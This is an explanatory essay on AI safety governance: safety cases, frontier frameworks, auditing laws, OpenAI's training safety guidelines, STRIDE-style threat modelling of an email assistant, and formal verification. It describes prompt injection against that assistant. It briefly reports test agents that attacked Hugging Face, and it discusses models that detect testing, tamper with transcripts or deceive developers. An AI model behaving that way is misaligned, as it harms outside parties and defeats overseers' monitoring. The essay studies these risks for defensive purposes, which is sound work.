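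In the safeguard step, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until it has added enough protection. This looks like a strict rule, but people have to judge both how much risk remains and how much is acceptable. The framework gives no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't tie each tier to particular safeguards.

For the sign-off, OpenAI writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board of its Irish subsidiary provides oversight for the EU. The company refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for details of who governs a deployment.

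An advocate of process can accept that people make decisions at every step. Under the framework, they must decide at a fixed point before deployment and leave a record that others can challenge. The quality of that record depends on how well they are required to argue for their decisions.

### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers justify their models with safety cases, under both self-regulation and government regulation. The method began in British nuclear regulation in 1965.

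A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be deductive, so that if all the smaller claims are true, the main claim must be true as well. They also separate what somebody measured from the useful conclusion drawn from it. For example, it takes some theory of what the tests cover to get from the measurement "we ran these tests and found no errors" to the useful conclusion "the program has no such errors".

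Here is a short safety case for the email assistant, assuming the company has adopted the CaMeL design and the rule about customer records.

Main claim: the assistant sends information from a customer's record only to that customer.

Argument: the main claim follows if these four smaller claims are all true.

1. Data can leave the assistant only by email. Evidence: the network settings, and 300 failed attempts to send data another way.
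2. The interpreter checks every email before it goes out, and knows which customer records the text draws on. Evidence: a review of the interpreter's code, and tests on sample emails.
3. The rule blocks any email containing information from a record unless it goes to the address on file for that customer. Evidence: a proof from the text of the rule.
4. The address on file belongs to the customer. Evidence: no customer has complained about a misdirected email this year.

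Claim 3 has the best support. For claim 1, the company wants to conclude that there is no other route, but it has shown only that 300 attempts failed. A complete and current network diagram would support this claim better than another 300 attempts.

Claim 4 is the weak one. If the addresses are right, nobody will complain, but people rarely find out that their data went to a stranger, so there may be no complaints even if an address is wrong. Suppose a misdirected email leads to a complaint one time in ten. Someone who put the chance that one email had gone to the wrong address at 50 per cent should still put it at about 47 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.9) after hearing no complaint. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence this way, by how much it favours the claim over its opposite.

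They also use "defeaters", which are recorded doubts about a step. A reviewer might write next to claim 4 that a fraudster could ring the help desk, pretend to be Ann and have her address changed. The company must then either answer the doubt, perhaps by having staff confirm each change with the old address, or accept it as a remaining risk. Somebody still has to think of the fraudster, but the doubt then stays in the file, so next year's reviewer doesn't have to think of it again.

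### What safety engineers think of AI safety cases

Some of the sharpest critics of AI safety cases favour safety cases in general. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, object mainly to the timing. Developers usually start an AI safety case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to deploy because they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Aircraft engineers do test what happens when birds hit a propeller, but this is a small part of their argument. An aircraft is safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, and engineers develop its safety case alongside it and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. By this standard, the company behind the email assistant should be able to point to its decision to keep untrusted text away from the privileged model, as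 well as to a list of attacks that failed.

The critics also find gaps in the arguments. A template by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber attack, without an argument to connect them. The critics object to a proposal to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because regulators adopted the method so that companies could argue from their own circumstances. They also question the narrow focus on catastrophe, asking whether a model's pursuit of badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

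People recommend safety cases for AI because the method has a record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that this record doesn't support a new method that uses the name without the techniques. The point seems right, but it shows only that the AI version needs its own evidence, not that it fails. Their alternative is a sketch of an argument covering weapons capabilities and models that deceive their developers. It also needs evidence, because they assembled it from published research and did not apply it to a real model.

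They also criticise the usual measure of risk, which combines a harm's probability with its severity. If the harm is the end of humanity, its severity is in effect infinite, so even a negligible probability makes the risk unacceptable. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible for the risk stop when the burden of further measures would grossly outweigh their benefit. This makes it possible to decide when a risk has been reduced enough, but someone must first judge what counts as grossly outweighing.

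Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI assurance could fail because it addresses the wrong risks, uses techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or is not explained to the public. They illustrate the first problem with aviation. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by engineers failing to check the system against its requirements, although the checks are mostly code reviews, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and testing, with very little formal verification. They trace the failures to the step where engineers confirm that the requirements deal with all the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, a hazard nobody had properly dealt with.

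This record supports process over proof, because ordinary procedure, though slow and expensive, has been enough for checking aircraft software. But it also shows where procedure stops helping. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case the most failure-prone parts of the job. They note that guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers only three of their eight engineering steps, and none of these failure-prone parts.

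Bloomfield and Rushby worry that the techniques used to test AI are too weak. Engineers of critical systems aim for failure rates of around one in a billion per hour. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a company would have to run the system for about three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years, without a failure. The usual tests of AI, such as attempts to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence by comparison. They therefore recommend putting a simple, well-checked guard around the AI and basing the safety case on the guard. They also warn that people who write a safety case usually hope it will succeed, so they want others to write counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe.

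### The Nimrod and safety on paper

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the government, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, and that the fire hazard went back to design changes made decades earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, leaving about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence accepted the work, and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, let it through.

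Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the deaths.

Defenders of safety cases reply that this condemns only bad use of the method. Haddon-Cave's conclusion supports them, because he thought the safety case had been the best chance to save the aircraft. He wanted to make the documents shorter and rename them risk cases, so that people would look for danger instead of confirming safety. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan think AI safety cases could also become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

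The reply is fair but incomplete. Ordinary conditions spoiled the Nimrod's safety case: a deadline, a contractor, and a general belief that the aircraft was safe. An AI company about to launch a model that has behaved well so far is in much the same position. A method that works only when its users are sceptical needs some way to make them sceptical, and the Nimrod's independent adviser didn't do that.

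### Do written procedures improve outcomes? The surgical checklist

Nobody has measured whether frontier safety frameworks prevent harm, partly because the harms they address are rare. The evidence for written checks is better in surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams using it stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, and confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics.

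The researchers compared 3,733 patients from before the change with 3,955 from after it. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. These effects are very large for a one-page checklist. But the study had no control group, the hospitals had chosen to take part, and staff knew observers were watching. At the four richer sites, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

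Ontario then told its hospitals to use checklists and to report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. The odds of death after the change were 0.91 times those before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario by up to a fifth, or not at all, but the data rule out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

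Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, suggested in an editorial on the Ontario study that the staff had probably not really used the checklist, whatever their hospitals reported. This is the same reply as for the Nimrod, and it is plausible, because Haynes and colleagues trained the teams and watched them, whereas Ontario issued an instruction and counted forms. But if he is right, requiring documents may do little for safety, because most organisations will meet the requirement by filling in forms, as Ontario's hospitals did. Ontario also had a lower death rate to begin with, which left less to gain.

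Even the better result has limited bearing on frontier AI. A surgical team knows which patient it should operate on, and everyone agrees that operating on the wrong one is bad. Whoever writes a checklist for a frontier model has to guess at hazards that nobody has seen yet. The checklist studies are more relevant to an ordinary product such as the email assistant, where much of the risk comes from people forgetting something they already know.

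### What the law requires, and what an auditor can ask

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds. Developers must also publish a report when they release a frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets developers choose their own thresholds and doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

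The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. The passage METR quotes asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This is stricter than California's wording, but someone still has to decide whether a tier that depends on "meaningful" assistance is measurable.

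Other American laws and bills deal with who does the checking. According to Lehane, California's SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence requirements. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to the governor. Lehane lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state measures that OpenAI has supported, and encourages other states to converge on the same safeguards.

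This could lead to two kinds of audit, one that checks whether a company followed its steps and one that checks whether the steps are good enough. In the email assistant example, suppose the company has a written procedure in which the help desk confirms changes of address. A compliance auditor would look at the help desk's log and see that staff ticked the confirmation box for every change. An auditor of sufficiency would ring the help desk, pretend to be Ann and try to get her address changed, and might succeed even though every box in the log is ticked.

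At a frontier company, checking compliance would mean asking whether the tests ran before deployment and whether somebody wrote down the justification. Checking sufficiency would mean asking whether the tests would have caught a model that could help a novice make a weapon, and whether the public would accept the risk that the company accepted. A law that makes companies comply with their own frameworks makes compliance easy to audit, but it gives the auditor no standard for judging sufficiency, so a company with a vague framework has less to fear than one with a demanding framework. Independent assessors could remove this advantage, but only if they are allowed to judge the framework itself and know enough to do so.

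### Safety cases before training continues

Most frameworks concentrate on releases, but by 2026 it was clear that a model could do damage before release. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) Ideally, OpenAI said, the documentation would amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

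The guidelines divide the technical work into training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. For example, OpenAI recommends that developers measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run may not continue. It also wants them to store the agents' transcripts so that nobody, including the agents, can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. The pause needs no judgement when it triggers, so it works even when staff are unavailable.

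The organisational rules address the faults that critics found in older safety cases. The journalist 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. When the safety case is finished, somebody from another team looks for holes in the argument and makes a separate estimate of the risk. They put their findings in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. These leaders include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leader of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. There must be a plan ready for pausing all the affected runs if somebody finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole.

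The dissent report is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the Nimrod's reviewers would have benefited from having to answer one. The veto lets a single doubter stop a run. Still, everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI and shares its commercial interests, and nothing prevents the dissent report from becoming a formality completed at the last minute. thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI genuinely implemented these measures.

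The guidelines partly address the complaint that AI developers start arguing for safety only when the model is finished. But, as The Indian Express noted, they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so a company that followed only them would have a safety case for training and a separate one, or none, for release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise this kind of division because a decision in one stage affects the hazards in the next.

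In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. The company says that these requirements slow down its releases. If so, OpenAI has kept to them despite the commercial cost, at least for now, which is better evidence that they are binding than any wording. But it also writes that its judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell from the text when that review is compulsory.

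## The case for expert judgement in threat modelling and mitigation

OpenAI's framework leaves several decisions to people, and those who favour expert judgement think safety depends mostly on how good those decisions are.

In the moderate version of their view, software and checklists handle whatever somebody has already worked out, while experienced people find the threats and choose the mitigations. *Three Threat Modeling Automation Conjectures*, from the security testing firm NetSPI, argues that threat modelling exists to support decisions, so a company can automate it only as far as it is willing to automate those decisions.

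Much of threat modelling can still be automated. O'Reilly's book chapter *Automated Threat Modeling* describes tools that let engineers describe a system's parts and connections in code. A program checks that description against a set of rules and reports likely weaknesses, such as a connection on which an eavesdropper could read sensitive data. If the rules are correct and the description is accurate, interpreting the result takes no special talent. But specialists have to supply the rules, and someone has to notice when the description leaves something out.

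The strong version of this argument is that checks are of little use without experts, because a check covers only the danger its author had in mind. Suppose the email assistant passes every test of the limit on outgoing data. The company still doesn't know whether a forger could get the assistant to confirm false bank details, and the passed tests may make its managers less likely to look for that threat. Aviation seems to support this view, since Bloomfield and Rushby blame missed hazards for the failures there.

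However, aircraft engineers also check their systems thoroughly, and there would presumably be more crashes if they stopped. Checks also let people benefit from expertise they don't have. Alice can protect her message to Bob with a keyed code without knowing much about attackers, because the code's designer did. So the strong version goes too far, though it has a point about where the remaining problems will be. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, expects that as safer programming practices remove memory errors such as buffer overflows, the design problems that threat modelling exposes will matter more. On that view, successful formal checks make the experts' share of the work more important.

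### Four questions

Adam Shostack led the design of a threat modelling tool at Microsoft and now trains companies in the practice. His outline of it is the most widely used, and consists of four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Adam Shostack refined the wording of his four threat-modelling questions between 2006 and 2014, and he asks people not to rephrase them. He uses "What are we working on?" because "What are we building?" would lead a team to go over the whole system again, when it can most easily change the part it is working on now. "What can go wrong?" avoids arguments about what counts as a threat. He uses "What are we going to do about it?" because a team can also eliminate a risk, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, and "How are we going to fix it?" would leave out some of those options.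 In one of his examples, a team realises that photographs of customers' identity documents would be a burden to protect and that nobody uses them after sign-up, so collecting them isn't worth it.

As a procedure, the four questions set only the topics, so a beginner can answer them all and still produce a poor threat model. Many practitioners nevertheless want beginners to try. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* recommends the practice to everyone, which is in tension with leaving it to experts. The two positions are easier to reconcile because the work takes two kinds of knowledge that few people have together. Developers know how the system works and what they can change, and security specialists know how people attack such systems.

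### STRIDE and its weaknesses

To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The initials stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (doing something without permission).

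Analysts usually start from a diagram of how data flows through the system. *STRIDE-per-element* examines each part of the diagram, using a chart of which threat categories apply to each kind of part. *STRIDE-per-interaction* examines each exchange between parts instead, as *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) explains.

STRIDE, Microsoft's method for generating threats, is easy to learn and covers conventional software well, but *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) lists several well-documented weaknesses. The number of threats becomes very large for any system diagram of realistic size, and the results depend on the quality of the diagram. STRIDE has no built-in way to rank risks, and Microsoft's companion scoring system, DREAD, fell out of favour because the scores were too subjective. STRIDE also leaves out who the attacker is and whether he had permission. For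 example, an administrator who steals data using rights he legitimately holds has not elevated his privileges. Beyer works for a security firm and is proposing his own method, but that method still uses STRIDE to generate threats.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, watched two teams of automotive specialists analyse an app that updates vehicle software. One team used STRIDE. The other used a variant that first identifies the most important assets and then follows them through the diagram. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats, but 15 had too little detail to judge. (One entry read, in part, "The phone can be hacked.") It found four high-priority threats. The other team listed only 13 threats, but these included the same four and four more high-priority ones. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, so it had not run out of time. Tuma and colleagues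 acknowledge that, with seven participants, the difference may have come from the people rather than the method.

Threat modelling's dependence on the diagram is easiest to see in beginners' work. In two of the terms covered by *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024), most student teams with a middling score drew only a high-level overview that did not include all the components and trust boundaries. However carefully a team applies the six categories, it will not find threats at a boundary missing from its diagram.

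Categories can also lead people to absurd questions. NetSPI gives the example of a smart toaster that gets a new setting for raisin bread, so an analyst has to work out how someone could repudiate a raisin. Other systems are meant to allow the "threat". A secret ballot has to let voters deny how they voted, and support staff often need to log in as a customer.

### What changes when the system is an AI

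Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, names three properties of AI systems that disrupt the usual method of threat modelling. The same input can produce different outputs, so analysts have to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe cases. Models tend to follow instructions, even those in text written by strangers. AI agents use tools and keep memories, so one failure can lead to others. If the email assistant kept notes on each customer, a hostile message on Monday could affect a reply on Thursday.

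Microsoft advises teams to start with what they want to protect, including things not in any database, such as users' trust in the answers. It also advises them to treat the step that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, although an ordinary diagram of the email assistant would show that step as an arrow. Its guidance also covers harm without an attacker, such as when someone mistakes a made-up answer for expert advice.

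Microsoft recommends ranking risks by impact alone, rather than by impact multiplied by likelihood, and using likelihood to choose the kind of response, because an event that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global product. This is sensible for Microsoft, but a company that answers 150,000 emails a year would have a one-in-a-million accident about once every seven years. Such a company can reasonably keep ranking accidents by impact multiplied by likelihood, but not attacks.

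Shostack's standard options for handling threats include accepting and transferring risk, so Microsoft exaggerates a contrast in its guidance when it writes that traditional threat modelling assumes people can remove risks completely. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down that I’m not*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) asked 12 medical device security experts to think aloud about threats to mock devices. All 12 concluded at some point that they would have to leave part of the risk to someone else, such as the hospital or the patient.

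*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) is a companion to STRIDE for language models. It lists prompt injection, hallucination (output at odds with the facts), anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), answers that nobody can explain, problems in the training data, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and bias. Shostack intends these as "prompts, rather than categories", so an analyst uses each one to think of specific threats without worrying about which one a threat belongs to. He leaves out mitigations on purpose, partly because they change faster than the threats.

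Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, reports that client engineers who worked through longer catalogues kept arriving at things they already knew, and concludes that they do not need a longer checklist. Dandy works for Shostack's company, which sells the alternative, but critics make the same complaint about STRIDE's long lists.

### A threat model for the email assistant

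Suppose the company is about to launch the assistant in its original form, without the CaMeL design or the rule about customer records. Its engineers draw the following diagram, where dotted lines mark trust boundaries.

```
          :                                               :
 sender --:--> mailbox --> controller --> mail server ----:--> recipient
          :                 ^      ^                      :
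          :                 |      |                      :
          :                 v      v                      :
          :              model   customer database        :
          :                                               :
```

They then apply STRIDE to each element. The usual chart assigns all six threat categories to each program (the controller, the model and the mail server). It assigns tampering, disclosure and denial of service to each of the two data stores and eight data flows, and spoofing and repudiation to both the sender and the recipient. That makes 18 + 30 + 4 = 52 questions. These are some of the answers.

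| Category | A threat to the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes from a forged address and passes for Ann, a customer. |
| Tampering | Instructions hidden in an email change what the model does. |
| Repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a change, and the company kept no log. |
| Information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's record. |
| Denial of service | Someone sends 50,000 long emails, and real customers wait for days. |
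| Elevation of privilege | A message gets the model to request records that its sender has no right to see. |

PHANTOM-B adds other risks. The assistant might promise a refund the company doesn't offer, or give worse answers to people who write in a language the model handles badly.

A careful beginner could get this far, and the list is useful. But an experienced analyst would probably question the diagram first. If the company rents the model from a provider, every prompt sends a customer's record outside the company, so the diagram needs a third boundary. The diagram also leaves out the help desk, which can change the address on a customer's file, and whoever can edit the standing instructions.

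She would then ask who would have a reason to attack, because the answer depends on the company even when the diagram and the 52 questions are the same. If the company sells garden furniture, the most likely attacker is a fraudster who wants customers to pay their invoices into his account, though a bored stranger might also try to make the assistant write something embarrassing. If it is a clinic, the attacker might be a patient's former husband who knows her date of birth and her mother's maiden name and wants her new address.

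She would also ask what the company cannot do without. The furniture company managed without an assistant until last month, so it can survive a day without one. Denial of service therefore belongs near the bottom of its list, although it accounts for 13 of the 52 questions. Getting a useful answer from the managers takes some skill. In interviews for *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), researchers who study how ordinary people think about threats said that direct questions about privacy or security got them little. When one asked participants what privacy meant to them, they said almost nothing. An analyst might do better to ask the head of customer service which email she would least like to see in a newspaper.

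Finally, she would look for the weakest assumption. The design depends on the provider keeping prompts private, the address on file belonging to the customer, and the model putting the company's instructions above a stranger's. The last is the weakest, since Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" and the assistant has no defence against it beyond the model's own behaviour. So she would assume that the model will obey whoever wrote the latest email. Any stranger could then use it to read every record and write to anyone, because it is allowed to do both. That conclusion covers many of the 52 questions, and it changes the problem from stopping bad instructions to limiting what the assistant can do.

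### Choosing between three mitigations

The company considers three limits. It could remove the assistant's ability to send mail, so that it only sorts messages and looks up records while staff write the replies. It could let the assistant write replies but require an employee to approve each one. Or it could let the assistant send mail without approval, but only to the customer addresses on file, and leave all other messages to staff.

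All the figures here are illustrative. The company gets 600 emails a day, 250 working days a year. Without an assistant, staff spend four minutes on each email, or 40 hours a day in total. If the assistant could send emails freely, attackers would get it to send 100 records to the wrong people and a forger's bank details to 10 real customers in a year.

| | Staff time per day | Replies that wait for staff | Records leaked per year | Forged bank details sent per year |
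|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sending | 25 hours | all | 2 | 0.2 |
| Approval of each message | 5 hours | all | 10 | 1 |
| Approved list | 6 hours | 15% | 5 | 10 |

The staff times assume two and a half minutes to write a reply with the assistant's help, half a minute to approve one, and the full four minutes for each of the 90 messages a day from people who are not on the list. Staff miss 2 per cent of attacks when they write the reply themselves and 10 per cent when they only approve it. The list stops most thefts of records, because the thief has to be a customer or to have had an address changed. But it does not stop forged bank details, which go to genuine customers.

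No option is best in every column, so the company has to decide how much each harm matters. At £20 an hour, staff time costs £125,000 a year with no sending, £25,000 with approval and £30,000 with the list. Suppose a leaked record costs the furniture company £200 and a successful fraud £3,000. For the clinic, whose records contain diagnoses, a leak costs £50,000. A third company is like the furniture company but takes only card payments on its website, so a forger gains nothing by sending bank details. The total yearly costs are:

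| | Furniture company | Clinic | Card-only shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending | £126,000 | £226,000 | £125,000 |
| Approval of each message | £30,000 | £528,000 | £27,000 |
| Approved list | £61,000 | £310,000 | £31,000 |

All three businesses have the same assistant with the same weaknesses, but they need different safeguards. The furniture company should have staff approve each message, and the clinic should not let the assistant send messages at all. The card-only shop should use the list if its customers would value instant replies, including at night, at more than £4,000 a year.

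The shop's answer differs from the furniture company's because of a fact about how the shop takes payment. The clinic's answer also depends on a value judgement. Most of the £50,000 is harm to the patient. If the clinic counted only the compensation it expected to pay, say £1,000 per leak, it would choose approval, which would cost £38,000 a year compared with about £128,000 for no sending. Testing the assistant can't settle whether the clinic ought to count the patient's harm in full.

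Someone who favours formalising could fairly answer that this is a formula, and that once the company has the numbers it can choose with a spreadsheet. A company that keeps records of its leaks will also have better numbers every year. Until it has those records, someone has to estimate the numbers and know which ones matter. For example, tired reviewers could easily miss half the attacks instead of a tenth. Approval would then cost the furniture company £50,000, which is still cheaper than the list, so the company needn't spend long estimating how many attacks reviewers miss.

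The choice of mitigation depends on context in other industries too. One of Thompson and colleagues' experts wanted messages signed in both a DNA sequencer and a surgical robot, but said the robot would need a very different implementation because a short delay matters there. Another said that hospitals, where such devices end up, differ so much that seeing one doesn't tell you what the others are like.

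### What experience is supposed to add

Experience is thought to help people recognise patterns, which O'Reilly says the human brain does better than a program. One of the medical device experts knew nothing about surgical robots, but looked at the robot's cart and suspected open network ports, because manufacturers tend to leave some open for sending out updates. All 12 experts jumped between threats, mitigations and patient safety rather than working through a list in order, and several began with a mitigation they had used before. They often covered STRIDE's threat categories without using its terms. For example, five never mentioned repudiation, but all five asked for audit logs, which guard against it.

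Experienced people are also more likely to question how a problem is framed. The email company asked which of three limits to put on sending. An expert might ask why a reply needs to contain anything from a customer's record. If it said "log in to see your order" instead, the assistant would need no access to the database, and nobody could steal records through the assistant. This would eliminate a threat that the three limits only reduce, though it would annoy customers who have no online account and wouldn't stop the forger.

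The hardest skill to teach is probably noticing what is missing. Shostack describes a student on one of his courses who called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good", even though it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter. Everything in the diagram may have been correct, so checking each item would not have revealed the omission.

Thompson and colleagues' study describes how experts work but offers no evidence that they work well, since it did not measure whether they found the right threats. None of the 12 experts looked for gaps in the threat model they had just made, which is a large part of Shostack's fourth question. That question began as a largely mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether some threats had been found, filed and fixed. The experts therefore skipped the step that is easiest to turn into a checklist, which is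 a good reason for even very experienced people to use one.

### Can anyone scrutinise a judgement?

An obvious objection to relying on experts is that they can use "judgement" to avoid questions. If a manager wants to launch, and an engineer with 20 years' experience says the risk is acceptable, nobody can show that she broke a rule, because there was none. Experienced people also believed the Nimrod aircraft was safe.

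Supporters of expert judgement reply that people can write down their reasons even where they can't write a rule. No statute lists everything that counts as driving without due care, for example, but a judge who finds a driver careless has to explain why, and a higher court can overturn the decision if the reasons are bad. Shostack likewise wants teams to record what they have decided not to do, and why.

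Beyer's method requires analysts to link each threat to a part of the model of the system, and each part of the model to a source, such as an interview or a configuration file. An analyst who can't trace a claim must delete it, mark it as an assumption or record it as an open question. A senior reviewer approves the work at each stage before the next begins.

For the furniture company, the record might read: "We chose to have reviewers approve each message. Our invoices ask for bank transfers, so forged payment details are our worst risk, and an approved list would not stop them. We assume that reviewers miss one attack in ten. We will reconsider if we stop taking transfers, or if a trial shows that they miss many more." A critic can dispute each of these sentences. To test the one-in-ten assumption, for example, she could send the reviewers 50 forged replies and count how many get through.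 The clinic could not copy the decision, but it could reason the same way and see where its own case differs.

Written reasons are a limited safeguard. People can invent a respectable justification for a decision they made for other reasons, and a reviewer who shares their interests may accept it. Beyer concedes that ranking threats by severity still depends on expert judgement, and that analysts will not always rank them the same way. He has tested the method only in professional practice, without a controlled study. Finding the flaw in an expert's argument also takes some expertise, so the scrutiny may stay within a small circle of people who trained together and work for one another's firms.

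The people with the most at stake are often outside that group. Shostack has compared the threat modelling that a system's makers can do with what outsiders such as consumers and researchers can do, given their different information, skills and choices. The clinic's patients don't have the diagram and never see the table of costs. If the clinic published its reasons, even a patient with no knowledge of security could object to the £1,000.

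## Can safety requirements be written precisely enough to check?

A company can write a rule in a few lines that stops its AI email assistant from sending one customer's record to another, because the assistant's software already stores records, recipients and addresses that a program can compare. The company would also like the assistant never to mislead a customer. Nobody has put that requirement into a form that a program can check, since whether a reply misleads depends on what the customer already believes and what she does after reading it. People who rely on proof expect engineers to write most of the important requirements as precisely as the rule about records. Their critics think the worst dangers from AI are more like misleading a customer, and so harder to specify.

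### Proofs about symbols and the physical world

Andrew Dickson makes the critics' case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Software consists of symbols, so a proof can cover a program completely, and Dickson accepts that use. But nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour, so a proof about them covers only a simplified model.

His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to make sure that faults in the lander's code would not cause a failure. Their proofs did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer that ran the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

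Dickson argues that proving safety against the gravest AI threats would require models far beyond today's science. Tegmark and Omohundro want a DNA synthesiser to run only with a proof of safety. Dickson says that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would mean simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from the state of that body, and Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of one human brain. Misinformation is even harder to model, because it isn't clear what to simulate. A chatbot's reply might end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out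 of context.

He also asks how a buyer would know that the synthesiser on her bench matches the one described in the proof and has no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor. If she uses a chatbot over the internet, she can't inspect anything. So a proof about a deployed system would also need continuous physical inspection, which he doubts AI companies would allow.

Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon help much with models and specifications. ARIA's change of plan, which leaves the proofs to AI, is consistent with his view.

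### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro answered that critics had misread the plan. He and Tegmark want engineers to write down safety properties they already know how to achieve, and then prove that a design has them. They don't claim that formal methods can discover the rules for any safety property somebody might want.

For the DNA synthesiser, he suggests a much simpler requirement than "the product is harmless". The machine should make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authority that has judged them safe. That authority could be a committee, like those that already approve risky work in biology laboratories. The proof would show that the machine never runs without a signature, and that it erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

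This answers much of Dickson's objection about biology, because nobody has to simulate a human body to check a signature. However, it leaves the hard question of which sequences are dangerous to experts. It is also much less than Tegmark and Omohundro offered in 2023, when they wrote of AI that provably never lies and never invents bioweapons, since a signature check establishes neither property.

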